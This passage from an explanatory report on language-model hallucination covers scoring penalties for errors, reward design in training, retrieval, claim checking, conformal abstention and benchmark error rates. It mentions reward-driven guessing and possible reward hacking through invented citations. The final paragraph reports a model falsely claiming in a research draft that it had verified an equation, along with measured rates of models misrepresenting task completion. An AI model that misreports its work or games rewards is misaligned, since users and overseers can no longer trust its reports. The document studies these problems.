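*q* − *L*(1 − *q*) = (1 + *L*)*q* − *L*

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model has probability *q* of being right, answering raises its expected score only if *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, answering helps whenever there is any chance of being right. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" scores 0.75 points and errors score 0, the threshold is again 75%.

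A small penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. For their Nature article, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA again, with somewhat different results from those that OpenAI had published earlier:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

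o4-mini wins on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini overtakes it as soon as an error costs more than about 0.08 points. With a penalty of 1, both would do worse than a model that never answers anything.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Developers are unlikely to agree on one penalty, because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, where each question states how the test scores errors and abstentions. A model can then guess only when guessing is harmless. They want these rubrics added to the benchmarks developers already use.

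When the question stated that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini abstained 1.5% of the time. It got 21.8% of the questions right, more than o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy before came from abstaining rather than knowing less. Its earlier abstentions were also fairly well chosen. About 43% of its original answers were right, but answering roughly another 62% of the questions raised its accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points, a success rate of about 9% on those additional questions.

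The main experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple measure against hallucination. Four frontier models from 2025 each answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows average scores per question without and with this check:

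| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

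Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score, although it cut errors sharply. The error rate, which is the difference between a model's scores with and without the penalty, fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

The design partly explains that result. When the question stated that there was no penalty, the check led the model to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so, as expected, accuracy didn't fall. With a penalty of 1, the check helped whether or not the question mentioned the penalty. Stating the rule mainly removes the conflict between doing well on accuracy and abstaining when errors are penalised.

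It also didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Another limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely state a penalty. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds in tests and still guess when someone asks a question without stating one.

### Whether rewards cause the guessing

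The experiment shows which measures a developer would adopt, but not whether scoring changes what models learn. Studies that vary the reward in reinforcement learning provide more direct evidence. In *KARL* (2026), researchers trained models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy improved, but the models entirely stopped abstaining and hallucinated at high rates.

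*TruthRL* (2025) explains part of why models still guess after training. The training method samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If "I don't know" and a false answer get the same score, training does not favour the abstention over the error. But an occasional lucky guess scores higher, so the model becomes more likely to answer next time. Rewarding abstentions more than errors made models abstain more often when they lacked the answer.

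*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model with the same full reward for "I don't know" as for a correct answer. The model could have earned the maximum reward by never answering, but a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour prevented this. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which covers many little-known subjects, and kept its original accuracy when it had to answer.

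These results support the incentive explanation, at least for short questions with a clear answer. It's harder to tell which rewards matter for the chatbots people use, because post-training also relies on human judgements. Mohsin and colleagues point out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings learn this preference, which changing the benchmarks wouldn't remove.

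*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested for the effect in twelve versions of open models from different stages of training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations increased it much further in post-trained models, but not in the three base models.

This looks like the result of a reward for seeming well sourced. But Naboulsi predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, and this didn't happen. A model that has simply learned to follow instructions might also supply citations whenever asked. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward is to blame is "possibly, but not proven".

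### Training a model to follow a threshold

If rewards cause guessing, better rewards should reduce it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this using the instruction Kalai and colleagues had suggested. Each training question stated a confidence threshold, and the penalty for errors matched it. The attempt failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often when errors carried no penalty.

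In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the training method scales rewards. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. If half of the responses in a group are abstentions, with a reward of 0, and half are errors, with a reward of −*L*, the average is −*L*/2 and the standard deviation is *L*/2. The abstentions then get +1 and the errors −1 whatever *L* is, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the model had little chance to learn what the thresholds meant.

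He and colleagues left out the division and scaled down the largest rewards and penalties as training went on. Their model, with 4 billion parameters, became more cautious as the stated target rose from 10% to 90%. The share of questions it abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points below the highest target.

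Training can also make a model abstain too much. If the model abstains in every sampled response, all the rewards are equal and provide no signal for it to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and calls its results a "dynamical caveat" to error penalties. Even when a scoring rule makes honest abstention the best strategy, training may not reach it.

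Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated its confidence *p* with each answer. In one version, the reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a correct answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when the stated confidence *p* equals *q*. A separate rule can then withhold any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. Wu and colleagues trained a small model this way on mathematics alone. On SimpleQA, its stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

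OpenAI argues that a model needs less ability to recognise its limits than to know the answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

### Whether models can tell what they know

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) suspect that models may never be able to separate their right answers from their wrong ones completely. They see this as a deeper obstacle than incentives. They think models answer factual questions better than they used to mainly because the models store more facts, not because they have become better at detecting which facts they lack.

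Calibration alone doesn't separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day can be calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Similarly, if a model gives every answer 60% confidence and the threshold for answering is 75%, it has to discard all of them, including the correct ones.

Researchers measure discrimination, a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Yona and colleagues report that published scores for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to give up 52% of its correct answers.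 With a score of 0.85 it would still lose about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at scores of about 0.95 or higher.

The SimpleQA results also show this trade-off, though it was milder for Gemini 3 Pro. The two-answer check reduced the share of wrong answers among the answers it gave from about 28% to 13%, but also removed 14% of its correct answers. The trade-off is useful, but the error rate is still well above 5%.

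The two explanations are compatible. Discrimination determines how many correct answers a developer must give up to avoid a given number of errors, and how many it is willing to give up depends on its incentives. Yona and colleagues write that companies are often unwilling to accept this "utility tax". But if they are right about discrimination, even models that better scoring had taught to abstain at sensible points would withhold many correct answers. They acknowledge the opposing view that models contain better information about truth than current methods can extract.

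They propose that models answer and say how sure they are. A guess marked as a guess isn't a hallucination, and users still get the correct answers they would lose if the model abstained. This works only if the hedges match the model's actual uncertainty, since a warning on every answer is useless. It also doesn't prevent errors the model is confident about. And a hedged guess has little value when the model has no information about a fact, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

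### Errors that incentives may not reach

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer has to continue the text and has no knowledge of the world to check it against, so it can't tell when to abstain. They think no reward could change this. Their evidence is a system that checks a model's claims against an external database and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails. In their tests, the system prevented every false answer.

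That shows that an external check can be enough, but not that it is necessary. A transformer can produce the text "I don't know", and Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that a model can learn when to produce it from patterns in its training data. GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no basis for abstaining. Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is more convincing as a warning that rewards won't bring the error rate to zero.

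Some errors also have little to do with either missing knowledge or rewarded guessing. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two similar scientists matched a description that contained one decisive fact. With only the two names as options, models chose wrongly 2.5% to 37.2% of the time, depending on the model. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues think a common association can override the decisive detail. For instance, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there. The scientist test required a choice, so it doesn't show whether the models would have abstained if they could. But a penalty for errors can help only if the model has some sign that it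 might be wrong.

### Whether developers have changed their scoring

Some developers have started to treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. By the threshold rule, a model maximises this score by answering only when it is more than 50% confident. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't attach numbers to the ranking.

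Accuracy still gets most of the attention. Google used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure when it launched Gemini 3, a use the test's creators hadn't intended. A chart by Yona and colleagues shows that most frontier models seldom decline to answer and make many errors on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test. The review described earlier found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models.

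OpenAI's own models haven't become steadily more cautious either. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set an accuracy record of 57% on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience, according to the website Live in the Future, but when it didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. The model came out two days after the Nature article, too soon to have been influenced by it, but seven months after OpenAI had published the same argument on its website.

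## How far mitigation has lowered the rate

Developers reduce hallucinations mainly by letting a model look facts up, training it to abstain, checking its claims after it has written them, or withholding answers that fall below a tested confidence threshold. These measures are consistent with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, because each either supplies information missing from the training data or makes the system say "I don't know" more often than its training text does.

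### Looking facts up

In retrieval, a program searches the web or a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt before the model answers. Kalai and Vempala assume that a model cannot tell which unobserved statements are true. But if the program finds a public register that lists Mia Holdner's date of birth, the model can use it to pick out one date among 365. Retrieval also reduces the need for the extra training that Li and colleagues recommend, since the model can read the fact instead of storing it. If the fact changes, someone can update the document without retraining the model.

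Retrieval works best together with abstention. Suppose a model knows none of the answers to 1,000 questions. The search finds a correct page for 900 of them, and the model misreads 3% of those pages, so it gets 873 questions right and 27 wrong. If it abstains on the other 100, the total stays at 27 errors, but if it guesses and nearly all the guesses are wrong, the total rises to about 127.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, measured the effect of retrieval in law. They put about 200 legal questions to GPT-4 without search and to commercial research tools that search databases of legal documents. A response counted as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. GPT-4 hallucinated 43% of the time and the tools between 17% and 33%. Two of the tools, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about 17% of the time. But Lexis+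 AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, whereas Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60%. The tools ran on models from 2024, so current versions may do much better.

Models can also misstate a document they are given. The company Vectara tests this by having models summarise short texts. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that, in Vectara's July 2026 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 3.3% and GPT-5.4, a newer model, had a rate of 7%.

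The main drawback of retrieval is that the model has to process much more text. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Ten retrieved pages of 2,000 tokens each would add 16 cents to a question that otherwise costs a tiny fraction of a cent to process. With the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, they would add 4 cents. The user also has to wait for the search.

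### Training a model to abstain

Post-training with the kinds of examples and rewards described earlier can teach a model to abstain. The model then declines to answer far more often than the people who wrote its training text did, so the calibration premise no longer holds. The model learns no new facts, so the errors that Li and colleagues describe become abstentions rather than correct answers.

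Training a model to say "I don't know" adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, but users lose some correct answers. The model that Gekhman and colleagues trained this way avoided about five errors for each correct answer it lost.

Giving up some answers to avoid errors is worthwhile for most purposes, but less so as the error rate falls. The easiest errors to avoid are on questions where the model's confidence is very low. To remove the rest, the model has to decline questions on which its confidence is fairly high and its answers are usually right.

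### Checking claims after writing

A system can also let the model write freely, then split the answer into separate claims, search for evidence on each one, and delete or correct the claims that fail the check. In terms of the reduction by Kalai and colleagues, the evidence makes the "is it valid?" task much easier. For example, a classifier that can do no better than chance on a stranger's birthday can do very well with access to the birth register.

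The earlier example of a biography with 20 statements, each with a 5% chance of being false, shows how much an imperfect checker can achieve. Without a checker, 64% of such biographies contain at least one falsehood. If a checker catches 80% of the false statements and wrongly deletes 5% of the true ones, each statement has a 1% chance of being false and surviving, so about 18% of the biographies still contain a falsehood. The average biography also loses about one true statement.

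A system that checks claims against a fixed database, like the one by Ackermann and Emanuilov, can answer only questions the database covers, and it repeats any mistakes in it. Checking against the open web lets a system answer questions on far more subjects, but it also exposes the system to far more unreliable pages.

Checking costs more than a single search because the system has to look up every claim. At 20,000 tokens of evidence per claim, checking the 20 statements in the biography would cost $3.20 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.80 with GPT-6.2 Sol. Those prices may be acceptable for a court filing, but they're high for a casual question.

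### Abstention with a statistical guarantee

Conformal abstention sets the confidence threshold in a way that guarantees a maximum error rate. It works with any model and any confidence score, such as how often the model gives the same answer when asked several times. To keep wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions, a developer could do the following:

1. Collect 1,000 questions of the kind users will ask, with their correct answers.
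2. Let the model answer each question, and record its confidence and whether the answer is right.
3. Find the lowest threshold at which the model would give a wrong answer to at most 49 of the 1,000 questions. Answers below the threshold count as abstentions.
4. Show users only answers that reach this threshold.

The limit is 49 errors rather than 50 because the calculation treats the next question as another error. That makes 50 errors on 1,001 questions, which is just under 5%.

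The guarantee follows from comparing the real threshold with the one the developer would set using all 1,001 questions, if the next question and its answer were known in advance. With that threshold, at most 5% of the 1,001 questions would get wrong answers. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the developer counts the next question as an error regardless of how the model would answer it. If the next question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,001, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is also at most 5%.

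The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but the model then has to withhold more correct answers. If a model gets 25% of questions wrong and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, it has to withhold about 80% of its answers, including about 80% of its correct ones, to cut wrong answers to 5% of all questions. With a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones, it withholds fewer correct answers, about half in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

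Guaranteeing a low error rate also requires many test questions. Even if the model makes no errors on *n* test questions, the method can't guarantee an error rate below 1/(*n* + 1). A limit of 5% therefore needs at least 19 questions, and a limit of 0.1% at least 999, each with a verified answer.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If a model answers a fifth of the questions and gets 5% of the total wrong, a quarter of its answers are false. The error rate is also an average over subjects. A model that errs on 1% of questions about celebrities and 41% of questions about little-known people meets the 5% limit as long as at least nine out of ten questions are about celebrities. If users start asking more often about little-known people, the guarantee no longer applies.

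*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method for longer texts that removes the least certain claims until everything left is correct with a chosen probability. The method could guarantee that 80–90% of outputs were fully correct while keeping most of the original text. The remaining 10–20% may still contain an error, which is a high rate for medical or legal advice.

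### What a hallucination rate counts

The company Artificial Analysis tests how well commercial models recall facts and how often they guess. The first version of its test, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions that a language model generated from academic and industry sources. They covered business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. A revised version from October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy. Some of the questions are public, but the scores of the 86 models tested at its launch differed by an average of only 0.2 points between the public and private questions, so models don't seem to have gained much by memorising the public ones.

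The published hallucination rate leaves out correct answers:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate measures how often a model states something false when it fails to give the right answer. Multiplying it by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

This makes a large difference for the 4.2% that Voss reports for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which the article says is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the model got exactly 45% right, it would answer 4.2% of the remaining 55% wrongly, which is about 2.3% of all questions. That share would be smaller if its accuracy were higher.

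The hallucination rate also depends on the model's settings. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists is a rounded 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort. At high effort, the model answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It therefore gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or 4.6% of all questions.

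Confusing the two denominators can make a model look much worse than it is. Voss writes that Grok 4.2 "hallucinated on roughly 22%" of the questions in the same test. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, one version of Grok 4.20 hallucinated on 22% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it must have hallucinated on less than 22% of all questions.

A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model learns more. Say a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 45. Its rate is 5 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 10%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 5 wrong answers, but its rate is now 5 out of 20, or 25%. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate by declining nearly everything. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small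 model.

### Current rates on difficult questions

The table converts published AA-Omniscience results into the two shares that matter most to users. "Answers given" leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original questions* | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
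| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8% | 13% |
| *Version 1.1* | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.2 are derived from their net scores, which are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

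When the test came out in November 2025, only three frontier models gave more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, Fable 5.2 gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, even though Artificial Analysis has removed the easiest questions. It improved on the older models mainly by answering more questions correctly. When it doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time, about as often as Grok 4 did.

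Google's two models make fewer errors because they abstain much more. Argon did not fully answer about half of the questions in version 1.1, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2. Which model is better depends on how harmful errors are. If a right answer scores one point and an abstention scores zero, Fable 5.2 scores higher than Carbon as long as the penalty for an error is below about 2.8 points.

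GPT-6 Astra and Argon were closer on the original questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 43 and 42 respectively, with a penalty of one point per error. With a penalty of three points, GPT-6 Astra would score about 6 and Argon about 28. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention, since the models' knowledge also differs. Argon's accuracy was 5 points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, but nobody outside Google can tell how much of this drop is due to Argon abstaining on questions it could have answered correctly.

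Not every new model has moved towards abstention. On version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50%, while its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had 59%, and GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore still guesses on most of the questions it can't answer correctly. It doesn't necessarily give more wrong answers than GPT-6 Astra, because the rate can also rise when a model knows more, as in the example above.

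The same model can have very different rates on different versions of a test. Argon's rate fell from 15% on the original questions to 4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Removing easy questions can't explain Argon's fall, because questions it answered correctly never counted towards the rate. Some other change in the questions, the grading or the model must be responsible.

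### Ordinary conversations and long answers

AA-Omniscience asks hard questions with short answers, and most people use chatbots for easier ones. OpenAI tests its models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and has another model with web access check the responses. AIGazine, a news site, gives these results from the system card for GPT-5.2, the report that OpenAI published with the model:

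| Model | Claims that are wrong | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns differ because a response contains many claims. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 6% of responses with seven or eight claims would contain an error. The second column, which leaves out minor errors, is therefore the better guide to whether a whole answer can be trusted.

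GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of the AA-Omniscience questions, but only 1.1% of its claims in the conversation test were wrong. The gap is this large because the two tests have little in common. Conversations contain many claims that are easy to get right, and the model mostly chooses which facts to mention. An AA-Omniscience question asks for one particular fact, often a specialised one. Neither figure is a general hallucination rate for GPT-5, and an engineer who looks up obscure specifications may see an error rate closer to 49%.

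OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on a deliberately difficult sample of conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported error significantly less often. Because the sample includes only conversations where an earlier model had failed, these error rates don't apply to ordinary use. The difference between the two results suggests that fixing known errors is easier than making a model more reliable overall.

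In long professional documents, a single false statement can matter more than the average error rate. Artificial Analysis now runs a test with the legal software company Harvey in which models complete 120 legal tasks. A document that contains a material hallucination, such as an invented case, gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement.

### Errors that survive

Checking whether a model repeats its answer does not catch errors it makes consistently. About a third of the errors by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 passed the two-answer check described in the previous section because the model gave the same false answer twice. Asking a third or fourth time would remove some of these errors, but not those the model repeats every time. A common confidence score also measures how often the model repeats an answer, so a consistent error can pass a conformal threshold. The conformal guarantee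 still holds on average, but it does not protect against an error on that particular question.

An outside source can correct such an error if the system consults it and the source is right. A citation alone is weak evidence that this has happened. Voss reports an October 2026 study by the marketing agency First Page Sage in which the three lowest-ranked AI platforms got citations wrong more often than they got answers wrong. A model can state a true fact and cite a page that doesn't contain it. For a lawyer, that error may be as serious as a false statement, because a judge will look up the source.

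Voss reports 1,598 US court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. This shows that many people submit a model's output without taking the simple step of looking up the cases it cites. The increase doesn't show that models invent citations more often, because many more lawyers may be using AI and courts may have become better at spotting invented citations.

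False premises in questions can cause errors that a better search may not fix. Magesh and colleagues asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the decision in which the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI, which had access to a legal database, didn't correct the mistake and added false information about the case. If a system searches only for reasons for the dissent, it may find accurate pages about the case and Ginsburg's other dissents. To avoid the error, it has to check whether she dissented before it answers.

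Models also make false statements about their own work. During internal use at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to claim falsely that it had computed and verified an equation. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning showed that it had the correct information, so neither a missing fact nor a poor memory explains the false statement. In OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT use, GPT-5.6 Sol had about 30% fewer cases than GPT-5.5 of misrepresenting whether it had completed a task. A web search or a larger memory won't help with such claims, but a user can catch them by checking the record of what the program ran.
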